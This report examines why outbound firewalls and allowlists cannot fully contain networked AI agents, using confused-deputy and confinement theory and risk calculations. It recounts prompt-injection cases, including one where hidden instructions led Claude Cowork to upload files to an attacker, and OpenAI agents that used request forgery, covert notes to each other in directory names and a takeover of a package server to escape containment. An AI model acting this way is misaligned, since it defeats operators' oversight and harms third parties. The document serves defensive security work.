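# Why outbound firewalls are not enough to contain networked AI systems

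## What does an outbound firewall do for an AI system?

A firewall filters network traffic. The familiar kind keeps strangers on the internet from connecting to machines inside an organisation. An outbound firewall controls which connections those machines can make to the outside. Companies that run AI agents use outbound firewalls to limit what an agent can do to other systems and what other people can do through the agent.

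An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run code and send network requests over many steps. The model writes a command, a program around the model runs it and adds the output to the text the model reads, and the model writes the next command. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) describe this loop in detail in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. They add that an agent working on a user's behalf needs keys and account credentials for the services it uses, which makes it worth attacking.

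Careful operators run the agent's code in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep the code from affecting other systems. An outbound firewall policy, enforced outside the agent, determines which network connections may leave the sandbox. The policy is usually an allowlist, which permits connections to listed destinations and refuses all others. A machine or service on the list is a permitted endpoint. (Security writing also uses "endpoint" for a user's laptop or phone, but this report does not.) The argument against relying on firewalls is that an allowlist limits where an agent may connect without ensuring that the permitted endpoints are safe to contact.

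### Why agents need a network

The simplest policy would block all outbound connections. Writing for Vercel, a cloud company that offers sandboxes, Tuttle (2026) acknowledges in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* that this closes the network path, but argues that it makes many jobs impractical. An agent may have to copy a code repository, install a package, call a model, query a database or upload its result.

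An agent needs to reach its model at every step, and the model generally runs on its provider's servers. Designers can route that traffic around the sandbox. The AI evaluation organisation METR does this on Hawk, the platform where it tests agents. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* explains that a trusted program outside the sandbox makes all the model calls, and that the sandbox holds neither a provider's key nor the address of the model service.

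Packages are harder to do without. Most software depends on other people's libraries, and an agent that has to fix a program must often install them before it can run a single test. The code-hosting company GitHub therefore gives its Copilot coding agent a default allowlist, and GitHub's description of that list shows how wide an ordinary policy can be. It covers package repositories for common operating systems, container registries such as Docker Hub, the package registries of a dozen programming languages, certificate authorities, and the hosts from which the agent downloads web browsers. Organisations then add hosts of their own. One common addition is a package proxy, an internal server that fetches and stores software packages so that sandboxes need not contact public registries. (In the OpenAI incident of July 2026, the service that failed was a permitted package server.)

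Agents also read web pages to find documentation or current facts. An allowlist works badly for this because nobody can list in advance every site a search might return.

### What the policy has to contain

In prompt injection, the best-known threat, someone plants instructions in text that the agent will read, and the model follows them. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two proprietary agent products in 2025. One was an assistant that reads bug reports and proposes fixes. The testers hid instructions in a report so that the model received them in full but a person looking at the page saw nothing odd. In the other product, once the testers had their own code running, they found no limit on outbound connections. An allowlist would have narrowed where the code could send what it found, though it would not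 have stopped the code from running.

A second danger is malicious code that the agent installs. Pirch and colleagues report that in February 2026 the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious third-party "skills", add-ons that extend an agent's abilities and sometimes include programs. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* lists preventing the loading of malicious code from outside and preventing data theft as aims of GitLab's network restrictions. A firewall blocks the download of a malicious package from an unlisted site, but if the package is in a public registry on the allowlist, the firewall can only stop the installed code from contacting unlisted machines.

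Even with no attacker involved, an agent that meets an obstacle may try a forbidden route around it. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) starts from the assumption that an agent will try to communicate over unintended channels and will abuse legitimate ones. It also notes that agents have surprisingly many tricks for completing a task. Neither a prompt instruction not to use the network nor a setting that the agent can edit is a defence against this.

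The filter treats all of these cases alike because it acts on the connection without access to the reason for it. This is an advantage, since nobody has to spot the planted sentence or judge the package before the rule applies.

### Following one request out of the sandbox

GitHub's agent firewall is a convenient example because GitHub has published its design. The firewall is part of GitHub Agentic Workflows, a service that runs coding agents as automated jobs, such as sorting bug reports, analysing failed builds and updating documentation. The service entered public preview in June 2026 (GitHub, 2026). The agent runs in a container, a walled-off group of processes on a host machine. A second container runs Squid, an open-source proxy program, and the two containers share a private network.

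Whoever sets up the job also writes the allowlist. GitHub's *Network Permissions* explains that they can list single domains or use shorthand for a group of them, such as "python" for the Python package hosts. A listed domain also admits all its subdomains. In Hawk's strict mode, METR instead made each entry match one exact hostname, so a download from the model library Hugging Face fails until someone also lists the separate hosts that deliver the files. Exact matching is less convenient, but allowing all subdomains admits machines that nobody considered.

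Suppose now that the agent runs a command that fetches data from api.github.com.

**Name lookup.** The command first has to turn the name into a numerical address, so it queries a name server, part of the internet's directory system (DNS). A filter at this point can see the name, but not whether a connection will follow or what the program would request from that host. The lookup can also carry data out, because someone can encode data in the name. GitHub's *Security Architecture* for the firewall addresses this by allowing queries only to approved name servers, by default Google's. This prevents direct contact with a hostile name server, but it seems weaker than GitHub suggests, since an approved server will ordinarily forward a query about an unfamiliar name to the server responsible for it, which could be the hostile one. Vercel's firewall also applies the domain policy to lookups. Hawk's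 tightest configuration goes further by having a machine outside the sandbox answer every lookup with a placeholder address, so the sandbox never receives a real one.

**Address and port.** The command then opens a connection to the address on port 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic. A filter at this level can read the two addresses, the port and the protocol, but not the hostname. An address is a poor substitute for a hostname. Tuttle points out that modern services change their addresses and that one address may serve many unrelated hostnames, though address rules still suit fixed infrastructure and private networks, and they work for any protocol.

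GitHub's filter relies very little on addresses to judge destinations. Rules inside the agent's container catch traffic on the two web ports and redirect it to the proxy, even if a program ignores its proxy settings. A second set of rules runs on the host machine, outside the container. In simplified form, one rule lets the proxy send traffic out, two let lookups reach the approved name servers, one lets traffic reach the proxy, and the last drops everything else. If the agent starts more containers, the host's rules catch their traffic too. Other protocols, such as the remote-login protocol SSH, fail.

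A forward proxy, such as Squid, is a server that makes outside connections on behalf of the machines behind it. Squid can learn which host a client wants without breaking any encryption, because an encrypted web connection normally opens with an unencrypted greeting that names the host. Squid checks that name against the blocklist, then the allowlist, and refuses the connection if the name is blocked or appears on neither list. For api.github.com, which is on the allowlist, Squid opens the connection and passes the encrypted traffic through without reading it.

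The proxy can read the host and port of a connection, but little else. It can barely distinguish a request to read a public file on api.github.com from a request to post a stolen password in a comment there, because both are encrypted connections to a permitted host.

**Decryption.** To tell those requests apart, an operator can have the proxy decrypt them. GitHub offers this option but leaves it off by default. When a job starts, the firewall creates a certificate authority, a credential that can certify the identity of websites, and installs it in the agent's container. The proxy can then impersonate the destination, decrypt the request, check it, and send it on over a new encrypted connection. Because the proxy can read the full web address and the headers, a rule can allow one organisation's repositories and block the rest of the site. However, decryption breaks programs that accept only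 one particular certificate, and it exposes everyone's traffic to the proxy in readable form. GitHub limits this exposure by creating a new authority for each session, valid for a day at most, and deleting the key afterwards.

METR uses decryption to also restrict the kind of request. For ordinary listed hosts, Hawk's proxy accepts only the web methods meant for reading, with at most one byte of attached content. An exception for three code-hosting sites lets an agent copy a repository from them, but not push changes back. These limits considerably reduce how much data an agent can send out, but METR acknowledges that a program can still put data into the path, query or headers of a read request. The limits also don't control what the host does with a request.

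### Why the agent cannot rewrite the rules

Some of the redirection rules sit inside the agent's own container, where code with enough privilege could delete them. Linux divides the full powers of its "root" user into separate capabilities, and the one that covers network configuration, including firewall rules, is CAP_NET_ADMIN. The set-up program needs this capability to install the redirection, but drops it before the agent starts, as GitHub's *Security Architecture* for the wider workflow system confirms. Without the capability, neither the agent nor a package it installs can change the rules, whatever text the model has read.

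The host's rules are a backstop. If the redirection inside the container never loads, traffic goes straight toward the internet and the host drops it. If Squid crashes, connections time out. GitHub names one failure that would let traffic out, in which someone with root access on the host removes the host's rules. The company accepts that risk, reasoning that such a person could already read the secrets and alter the code.

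GitHub has since made the design less dependent on such rules. GitHub's *Self-Hosted Runners*, which covers jobs on customers' own machines, describes a default mode in which the agent's network has no route to the internet. The only way out is through the proxy, which is connected to both that network and the outside. The redirection rules and dropped capabilities remain as extra layers. This design is sturdier because deleting the right rules, which opened a path under the older one, no longer does so. Vercel achieves a similar result by running its firewall on the host, where even a program with root access inside the sandbox can't reach it.

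### Flaws in the firewall and flaws behind it

Tuttle lists several ways that network boundaries fail: a name server left reachable from a sandbox that was supposed to be offline, an empty allowlist that the software reads as "allow everything", and a hostname that the policy engine and the proxy interpret differently. A firewall may also cover only part of a system. GitHub's separate firewall for Copilot applies only to processes that the agent starts through its command-line tool, not to the helper servers that supply the agent with other tools. GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may get past it. Engineers can fix faults like these by building a better firewall.

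Tuttle's list also includes a trusted package service turned into a relay. A better firewall does not help with that, because the policy intentionally allows connections to the service and the flaw is in the service itself.

Remote code execution (RCE) is a flaw that lets someone run their own code on a machine by sending it data over the network. For example, a programming mistake might make a library's web server treat certain search terms as commands. A visitor types one into the search box for book titles, and the page shows the time on the server's clock instead of a list of books. Showing the time is harmless, but the visitor could use the same flaw to run any other command that the search program has permission to carry out.

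Server-side request forgery (SSRF) is a flaw that lets someone choose network requests for a server to send, without giving them control of the server. For example, many chat programs show a preview when a user pastes in a link, which the chat server creates by fetching the page. If an employee at home pastes the address of a canteen menu that only machines inside the office can open, the chat server can fetch it because it is inside the office, and the employee sees the menu in the preview. The employee cannot run anything on the server, but has used it to read a page they could not open themselves.

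Neither flaw requires the sandbox to make a forbidden connection. According to University of Cambridge guidance on agent sandboxes, an agent can misuse its access to an allowlisted service even if the service has no flaw. METR says that none of its own network modes stops data sent to an allowed host, such as an upload to a package index.

Suppose the firewall works perfectly: every connection from the sandbox passes through it, the agent cannot alter it, and it reads each hostname correctly. The operator can then be sure only that the first connection out of the sandbox goes to a destination on the list.

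## Why does permission to contact a service amount to trusting it?

Operators usually want more from a firewall than control over the first connection. They want to know that an agent cannot send the company's files to a stranger or interfere with a machine that nobody put on the list. An allowlist cannot promise this by itself, for the following reason:

1. An outbound firewall policy controls which machines the sandbox may connect to.
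2. A permitted endpoint has authority of its own. It can store data, use its own credentials, and often open connections that the sandbox may not.
3. The sandbox's policy does not control how the endpoint uses that authority.
4. Therefore, whether the sandbox can affect anything beyond the list depends on the endpoint.

Premise 1 holds whenever the firewall works, and Premise 2 holds for nearly every service worth listing. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) points out that a package proxy checks who its callers are, runs software that has vulnerabilities, and talks to the public internet. The argument applies only weakly to a server that just hands out fixed files, holds no credentials and cannot connect to other systems, because such a server has very little authority.

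Premise 3 is easier to dispute. An operator who runs both the sandbox and the proxy can write a second policy for the proxy's connections. That is often a good idea, but the protection then comes from the second policy. An operator can also inspect the agent's requests before they reach the endpoint, which is a more serious objection.

A permitted endpoint won't necessarily fail, and allowlists are still useful because they block direct connections to every other machine.

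### Permission and authority

*Paradigm Regained*, a 2003 paper on access control by Miller and Shapiro, distinguishes a program's permissions from its authority. Permissions are the actions a program may perform on things it can access directly. Authority covers every effect it can cause, including through other programs. In the paper's example, Bob may not read a computer's password file, but Alice may, and she sends him copies. Bob therefore has the authority to read the file without having permission, and nobody has broken a rule. To discover Bob's authority, an investigator would have to know that Alice may read the file, that she may talk to Bob, and how she behaves.

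An allowlist grants permission to contact a service, but operators worry about authority, which includes what an agent can do through that service. If a sandbox may contact a proxy and the proxy may contact the internet, those two rules don't determine whether the agent can reach the internet, because that depends on what the proxy does with the requests it receives. *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* (Lampson, 1990) similarly observes that when the owner of each piece of information decides who may see it, no one can tell where the information may flow without knowing how every person and program with access will behave.

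### How the endpoint joins the trusted computing base

In security engineering, a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, whether or not anyone has confidence in it. An operator who accepts a default allowlist trusts every host on it in this sense, even though they may never have heard of half of them.

Lampson adds that a trusted system must be trusted *for* something, which is useful to remember when reviewing an allowlist. The operator of a package proxy may depend on it to refuse requests for anything except packages, to keep one sandbox's files away from another, and to deliver packages exactly as the registry published them. A proxy can do one of these jobs well and another badly. For example, it might deliver only genuine packages but forward a request that it should have refused.

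The trusted parts of a system together form its trusted computing base. NIST, the US standards agency, defines the term slightly differently in its glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)*, as all the protection mechanisms in a computer system that together enforce a security policy. A package proxy belongs to the base under this definition too if it has internet access and the sandbox does not, even though its purpose is to deliver software. The agent then stays off the internet only as long as the proxy refuses to forward arbitrary requests, so the proxy enforces the policy whether or not anyone designed it to. In *What Happened Between OpenAI and Hugging Face?* (2026), the security company Rapid7 drew the same conclusion from the July incident, that package mirrors and build systems belong to the security boundary if they are all that separates a capable agent from the internet.

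Sandboxes also depend on the operating system and on the hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart, and people still use sandboxes. But engineers have spent years hardening those parts against attack. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the hypervisor and the established isolation tools held up, while an allowlist proxy that Anthropic had built itself failed. Services on an allowlist often get even less scrutiny. GitLab observes that people typically judge each entry by what data could leave through it. That doesn't measure how well the service would withstand an attack from inside the sandbox.

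Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy raised this concern before today's agents existed, in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), which considers how to test an AI of human-level ability or above without letting it out. They noted that the container's security depends on the security of the software the AI interacts with. In their example, an AI learning to play a video game finds bugs that let it run code outside the game.

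### Transitive reach

The dependence can extend through several machines. A sandbox's transitive reach starts with the destinations it is permitted to contact. If any machine in that set is compromised, or forwards requests to destinations the sender chooses, the set also includes that machine's own permitted destinations. The same rule applies to each machine added, until there are no more to add.

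To find the sandbox's transitive reach R, we start with the machines on its allowlist. For each machine in R that relays or is compromised, we add every machine it may contact, and we repeat this until a pass adds nothing new. Let S be the sandbox, D(x) the set of machines that x may contact, and B the set of machines that relay or are compromised. Then R is the smallest set such that D(S) ⊆ R and D(x) ⊆ R for every x in R ∩ B.

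Suppose that the sandbox may contact only one package proxy, P, and that P may contact any machine on the public internet. While P only fetches packages, it is not in B, and R = {P}. The agent could still send a few characters of data to a registry in a package name, but P chooses the registry. If the agent exploits a request-forgery flaw in P, P becomes a relay and R grows to include the whole public internet, even though the sandbox's allowlist still has one entry and the firewall still enforces it correctly. R may then grow to include machines on private networks, because some public machines with routes into those networks are relays themselves or are easy to compromise.

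If P loses its onward route, D(P) is empty, and R is still {P} even if an agent gains complete control of P. P can then no longer fetch packages, so someone has to load them onto it another way. Onward routes include connections to the company's internal machines. A proxy with no internet access but a connection to the payroll database would put that database in R.

GitLab recommends an intermediate policy that lets the proxy contact only the registries it serves. If the proxy fails, R contains P and those registries. This set is far smaller than the internet, but an attacker can still receive data through a public registry that accepts uploads from anyone.

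The calculation also gives a rough measure of trust. Miller and Shapiro describe a worst-case bound on authority that uses only the arrangement of permissions and assumes nothing about how programs behave. The bound can reliably rule out an effect, but it can't confirm that one is possible. Putting every machine in B gives the equivalent bound here. An operator who believes that the agent can affect a smaller set of machines is trusting some endpoint not to relay and not to be compromised. For a proxy with open internet access, the worst-case set is enormous and the intended set is one machine, so the operator is trusting the proxy to keep the agent from affecting all the others. If an endpoint has no onward route, the two sets are the same.

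Miller and Shapiro would warn against always assuming the worst case. They argue that decades of security theory wrongly "proved" some policies impossible by treating every program as hostile, when some programs exist to limit what others can do. A well-built proxy is one such program, and it can justify a smaller estimate of reach if someone has checked that it behaves as the estimate assumes.

The set can also be too small, because it includes only machines reached through outward connections and leaves out those that connect inward to collect data. In May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face intrusion, agents in separate sandboxes at OpenAI began leaving notes for each other on a shared package server, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. They could have done this even without an onward route from the server. To include such effects, an operator would have to add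 every machine that reads from P. Some effects don't require the network. InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* describes attacks in which a coding agent stayed inside its sandbox but changed files that a trusted program outside later read and acted on.

### Three ways an endpoint extends reach

A permitted service can extend a sandbox's reach through its normal function, through excess authority, or through a software flaw. Keeping every permitted service fully patched addresses only the software flaws.

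Many services exist to store or forward what their users send. Anthropic learned from an outside report that attackers could exploit this in Claude Cowork, a desktop agent that runs code in a virtual machine. The machine's allowlist included Anthropic's programming interface (API), because the product cannot work without it. In the reported attack, a file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder, and uploaded them to that account. The firewall allowed the upload because the destination was on the allowlist, and the upload service worked as designed. Anthropic now thinks of an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", since it gives the agent every function it can reach through that domain.

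A service can also have more authority than its job requires, or give its callers more than they need. A program that installs packages only needs to download files, so GitLab advises operators to block its access to a proxy's administrative and configuration functions. GitLab also attributes the OpenAI agents' escape partly to the fact that the package proxy could contact the whole internet, when it needed to reach only its registries. OpenAI had given many research workloads the same credential for its package server, and the agents used that credential to build their message board without exploiting any vulnerability. In July, after agents had taken administrative control of the server, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads.

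The message board could count as either a normal function or excess authority. A server where people publish packages normally accepts files, but a sandbox that only needs to download packages has no use for that function. The distinction still helps in choosing a remedy, because an operator can remove unnecessary authority without losing anything, while blocking a function the agent needs also blocks some of its work.

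A software flaw can give a caller authority that nobody meant to grant. Request forgery lets the caller send requests through the endpoint, while remote code execution can give an attacker everything the vulnerable program has, including stored credentials and network access. The damage a flaw allows depends on the authority the service already had. A proxy that can contact two registries is much less useful to an attacker than one that can contact the internet.

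### The confused deputy

A program can misuse its authority even when its code contains no obvious mistake. The classic account is Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so engineers had given it permission to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user learned the name of the billing file and entered it. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

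Hardy considers what the compiler could have checked. Refusing to write files in other directories would have broken a useful feature. The programmers could not have excluded the compiler's own directory by name, because the name did not exist when they wrote the code, and some users might have had good reason to write there. A rule for the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have had to update the rules for each new sensitive file. The code that wrote the output had been correct until engineers gave the compiler its extra permission. A service that the firewall permits can likewise become unsafe when someone changes its permissions without changing its code.

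According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and had no way to specify which one to use. Tymshare first added a way to switch between the two, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify something and give permission to use it. Under this design, the user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file can't give the compiler a capability for that file.

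Miller and Shapiro illustrate the difference with two ways of copying a file on Unix. The command "cp" receives two file names, so it needs enough authority to open any file the user might name. The command "cat" can do the same job with two files that the user's command interpreter has already opened, so it needs no authority over any others.

A proxy that fetches any address it receives is in the same position as Hardy's compiler, since it uses its own network access to reach an address supplied by the sandbox. Request forgery is therefore a confused-deputy problem. Giving the proxy a list of forbidden addresses raises the same difficulty Hardy described with file names, because someone has to foresee every sensitive address and keep the list up to date.

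Remote code execution is different, because an attacker who controls the proxy can use its authority without confusing it. Capabilities would not prevent that, but they could leave the proxy with less authority for an attacker to use. The Tymshare story supports the conclusion that a service acting for others should not use its own permissions to carry out their requests. Hardy, whose company developed a capability-based operating system, goes further than the story supports and concludes that capabilities must be the foundation of a system.

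### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes the problem of running an arbitrary program so that it cannot leak information. In Lampson's scenario, a customer gives confidential data to a service, which is a program that someone else owns. If the service produces bad results, the customer at least has evidence of the fault, but there will usually be no sign that it has passed the data to its owner. For an AI agent, the operator is the customer and the code in the sandbox is the program to confine.

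Lampson lists ways a service can leak data that a designer might miss. The service can store the data until the service's owner next calls it, write the data to a file, or encode it in the bill. It can also open and close a file while another program checks whether the file is in use, which transmits one bit at a time. Or it can vary its load on the computer, which a program running at the same time can measure. Lampson calls this last kind of path, which nobody intended for communication at all, a covert channel.

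The simplest solution is total isolation, which forbids a confined program from calling any other program. Lampson rejects this as impractical because even ordinary requests to the operating system can leak information, so they would have to be forbidden too. He instead proposes a rule called transitivity, which requires that any untrusted program called by a confined program also be confined. A program is trusted if the customer believes it will neither leak the data nor help the confined program leak it.

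This rule, published more than fifty years ago, contains most of the argument about allowlists. The operator must either confine or trust each permitted endpoint. An operator can confine an internal package proxy by restricting its onward connections, but cannot confine GitHub or a public registry, because they belong to other organisations. An operator who puts a public service on an allowlist is therefore trusting it, knowingly or not.

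Confinement also requires that a program keep no information from one call to the next. A package server can't meet this requirement, because it has to store files for later callers. Lampson believed that careful designers could list the channels in a trusted system and block each one, but conceded that there was probably no rigorous way to find every channel in even a moderately complex system. He was also concerned only with information getting out, whereas an agent may change or damage the systems it reaches.

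### Does inspecting requests remove the need for trust?

Inspecting requests can close gaps that a list of allowed destinations leaves open. If a filter decrypts every request and stops the harmful ones, perhaps the operator does not have to trust the endpoint.

Anthropic fixed the Cowork problem with a proxy inside the virtual machine. The proxy intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API and passes only requests that carry the machine's own session token, so it rejects a request with an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that would make the server fetch something on the caller's behalf. Anthropic put the proxy inside the machine because its servers cannot distinguish Cowork requests from those of any other customer. This location probably has a drawback, since code that gained full control of the virtual machine might be able to tamper with the proxy.

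The fix works well because Anthropic's proxy can tell legitimate requests from the uploads in the reported attack by the token alone. Anthropic also runs the API and knows what its functions do. Few operators know as much about every service they allow. The proxy still depends on the API to link each token to the right account.

Inspection is harder when the meaning of a request depends on who reads it later. On July 5 and 6, OpenAI restricted the types of requests agents could make to its package server. On July 8, agents found they could put messages in the names of directories instead of in files. A filter could have read every name, but it would also have needed a way to tell which were messages.

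A filter can block requests that match a known attack, but undiscovered flaws are harder to guard against. To block every request that would trigger one, the filter's designers would need to know accurately how the endpoint's code handles every possible input, and with that knowledge they could repair the code instead. They can still block whole categories of request that the agent has no reason to send, which puts many flaws out of the agent's reach without anyone having to find them.

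The inspector also becomes part of the trusted computing base. It has to interpret data the agent wrote, and if it decrypts traffic, it handles unencrypted secrets. A flaw in the inspector could be worse than one in the endpoint, especially if the inspector handles all the sandbox's traffic.

Lampson proposed a stricter rule, called masking, under which the caller determines everything a confined program puts into its permitted channels. An operator could approximate this by writing the allowed requests in advance and letting the agent choose only among them. If there are 1,024 approved package files, each with one fixed request, each choice conveys at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, or about two letters of the alphabet, to anyone who can read the server's logs. Sending a one-megabyte file this way would take around 800,000 requests, although the agent could send somewhat more per request by varying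 the timing. The agent also could not exploit most software flaws, because it could not compose the unusual input needed to trigger them.

Under this arrangement the operator still relies on the endpoint to return genuine packages, but for little else. The agent, however, cannot install unapproved packages, search for documentation or upload its work. Inspection reduces the need for trust roughly to the extent that it limits what the agent can choose to send, but most operators give an agent network access so that it can make those choices.

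## Can one remote-code-execution flaw defeat the whole perimeter?

A single remote-code-execution flaw in a permitted endpoint can defeat the whole perimeter, however well the firewall works. It depends on what an attacker would gain by running code there. A flaw in a package proxy with open internet access would defeat the perimeter, but a flaw in a server that only hands out files to one sandbox would not. Most services lie somewhere between these two. "Attacker" here means whoever or whatever directs the code in the sandbox: a person who planted instructions in a web page, the author of a malicious package, or the agent itself, looking for a way around an obstacle.

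### What an attacker gains by running code on an endpoint

An attacker who can run code on a package proxy first gains the proxy's credentials. A proxy that fetches from a private registry holds a key for that registry, and code running as the proxy can normally read it. The key may also work from other machines, and it works until someone revokes it, so fixing the flaw doesn't necessarily end the attacker's access.

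The attacker can also read the proxy's stored data, which at a company may include unpublished code, access logs and whatever other users have uploaded. Besides using the proxy's onward connections, the attacker can send requests from it to other machines inside the company, which sometimes accept a request simply because it comes from an internal address.

The attacker's least obvious gain is influence over the proxy's other clients. If the attacker can alter a stored package, every machine that later installs it will run the attacker's code, unless the machine checks the package against a signature or fingerprint obtained elsewhere.

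An intruder can use each level of access to gain the next. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, quotes Hugging Face's first account of its July intrusion. In that account, the intruder went from running code on one processing worker to controlling the underlying machine, then obtained cloud and cluster credentials and reached several internal clusters over a weekend.

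How far an attacker gets still depends on the permissions of the exploited program. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well AI agents exploit software flaws, describes unauthorised code execution as demonstrating full control over the target system. That is accurate for a flaw in the core of an operating system, but too strong for one in a network service that runs under a restricted account. When agents took over OpenAI's package server in June, OpenAI found that their commands ran as the server's own service user. This gave the agents lasting control of the application, but not automatically of the whole machine.

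### What request forgery gives instead

Request forgery lets an attacker use the server's connections, but not read its files, install programs on it or keep access once someone fixes the flaw. The attacker can't get the server's credentials unless the server attaches them to the forged request or an internal service gives secrets to any caller on the network.

An agent that only wants to reach the internet may just need a server with internet access to send requests for it. OpenAI's agents got online in May through a request-forgery flaw, weeks before any of them could run commands on the package server. So for a proxy with open internet access, the claim that one remote-code-execution flaw can defeat the whole perimeter is, if anything, too modest, because a less serious flaw is enough.

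### When the claim holds and when it fails

The claim holds if the endpoint has an onward route to something the sandbox may not contact, or has authority that is valuable elsewhere, such as a working key or control over packages that other people install. It fails if the endpoint has neither. Four imaginary endpoints show the range:

| Permitted endpoint | Onward route | Other authority | What one remote-code-execution flaw opens |
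|---|---|---|---|
| Package proxy with open internet access | The public internet | Registry keys; packages that others install | Nearly everything the firewall blocks |
| Package proxy limited to its registries | A few registries | Registry keys; packages that others install | Those registries, and the proxy's other clients |
| Offline package server shared with the company's build machines | None | Packages that the build machines install | The build machines |
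| Offline file server used by one sandbox | None | None | Only the server itself |

The offline server shared with the build machines is the easiest to misjudge, because even without an internet connection it can still pass altered software to machines that have one. Separating its clients would help more than tightening its firewall.

Even the offline file server gives an attacker extra computing power and a place to work that the sandbox's monitoring may not cover. The server stays offline only if the attacker can't restore the missing route, so the rule that blocks the route has to be on another machine, much as GitHub keeps its backstop rules outside the agent's container.

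A flaw in a proxy helps only an attacker who knows about it and can exploit it, so "defeats the whole perimeter" is also too broad. The firewall still blocks ordinary malicious code that simply tries to contact its author's server.

Large public services nearly always meet the condition. A code host or public registry has internet access, credentials and an enormous number of clients, so an attacker who ran code there could do great damage. But such a service has also had to withstand attacks from the whole internet for years, and its operator probably employs people to watch for them. An internal package proxy may never have been exposed to a hostile client until someone connected a sandbox to it. The main uncertainty with a public service is therefore how likely an attacker is to find a flaw.

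### How the risk grows with the length of the list

Let pᵢ be the probability that, during some period, endpoint i has a flaw that the attacker could exploit. The probability that it has none is 1 − pᵢ. If the endpoints are independent, the probability that none of the n endpoints has such a flaw is the product of these terms, so the probability that at least one does is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

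With p = 1% for every endpoint, P is 1% for one endpoint, 9.6% for ten, and about 87% for 205, the number of domains on one real allowlist. These inputs are illustrative, not measurements, and the result is sensitive to them:

| Chance per endpoint | 1 endpoint | 10 endpoints | 205 endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 18.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 87% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | over 99.9% |

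The risk depends as much on the length of the period as on the number of endpoints. If each endpoint has a 1% chance per month of having an exploitable flaw, and these chances are independent across endpoints and months, ten endpoints have about a 70% chance of at least one such flaw within a year.

Real endpoints also differ in risk. If nine well-maintained services are at 0.1% each and one neglected service is at 10%, P = 10.8%. Removing the neglected service lowers P to 0.9%, while removing the other nine only lowers it to 10%. An operator with limited time should therefore look for the worst entry on the allowlist before trying to shorten the list in general.

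The formula assumes that flaws in different endpoints are unrelated, but many services run the same web servers and encryption libraries. Suppose ten endpoints all run the same version of the same proxy, and any exploitable flaw is in that shared code. The chance that at least one endpoint has a flaw then drops from 9.6% to 1%, because only one piece of software can go wrong, but a flaw in it makes all ten fail together.

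Whatever the relationship between endpoints, P is at least the largest single pᵢ and at most the sum of them all. For ten endpoints at 1%, P is between 1% and 10%. For 205, it is between 1% and 100%, so the 87% figure depends heavily on the assumption that the endpoints are independent. Counting domains can mislead in the same way, since one service may use several, as Hugging Face does for its downloads.

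**Endpoints without onward routes.** A flaw matters to the perimeter only if it opens something new. Let qᵢ be the probability that an exploited flaw in endpoint i gives the attacker access or authority beyond that endpoint. The formula then becomes

P = 1 − (1 − p₁q₁)(1 − p₂q₂)…(1 − pₙqₙ).

An endpoint with no onward route and no valuable authority has q = 0 and adds nothing to P. If only five of the 205 endpoints had either, and q were 1 for those five, P would fall from 87% to 4.9%. A list of public services is unlikely to meet this condition, because almost all of them have routes to the internet. To get a similar result, an operator would have to replace most of them with internal copies that have no such routes.

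### Why layers in series behave differently

An attacker needs only one endpoint on an allowlist to fail. By contrast, when barriers stand one behind another, the attacker has to get through all of them. If the barriers fail independently, their failure probabilities multiply, so two barriers that each fail 1% of the time both fail only 0.01% of the time.

Suppose that ten internal services each have a 1% chance of an exploitable flaw, and that a second firewall limits their own connections. The chance that at least one service is exploitable is about 9.6%. If the second firewall fails 5% of the time, the chance that an attacker gets through a service and past that firewall is 9.6% × 5%, or about 0.5%. Cutting the ten services to one without adding the second firewall would still leave a 1% risk.

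A second proxy adds almost no protection if it has the same flaw as the first. If each proxy fails 1% of the time, two in a row would fail together 0.01% of the time if their failures were independent, but with a shared flaw they fail together 1% of the time. OpenAI's lessons from the incident include making security controls independent of one another.

It is hard to make barriers fail independently against a capable attacker, even when they share no code. An agent skilled enough to break the first barrier is more likely than average to break the second. Multiplying the separate failure rates therefore probably underestimates the chance that both barriers fail, and the error grows as agents improve.

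### Turning a known flaw into an attack

The probability p is the chance that a usable flaw is present multiplied by the chance that the attacker finds it and turns it into a working attack. AI can lower the first chance by helping defenders repair software, but it can also raise the second. Using invented numbers again, a 50% chance that a flaw is present and a 2% chance that the attacker exploits it give p = 1%. If AI halves the first chance and multiplies the second by ten, p becomes 25% × 20%, or 5%. The risk for ten endpoints then rises from 9.6% to 40%, even though each endpoint is half as likely to have a usable flaw.

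ExploitGym measures part of the second chance. It contains 898 tasks, each built around a real flaw in existing software: 520 in ordinary open-source programs, 185 in V8 (the JavaScript engine in Chromium-based browsers), and 193 in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). The agent receives the program's source code, a description of the flaw, and an input that triggers the flaw but isn't yet an attack. It has two hours to obtain a secret value that it can reach only by running code without authorisation. Another AI agent checks whether the attack used the intended flaw.

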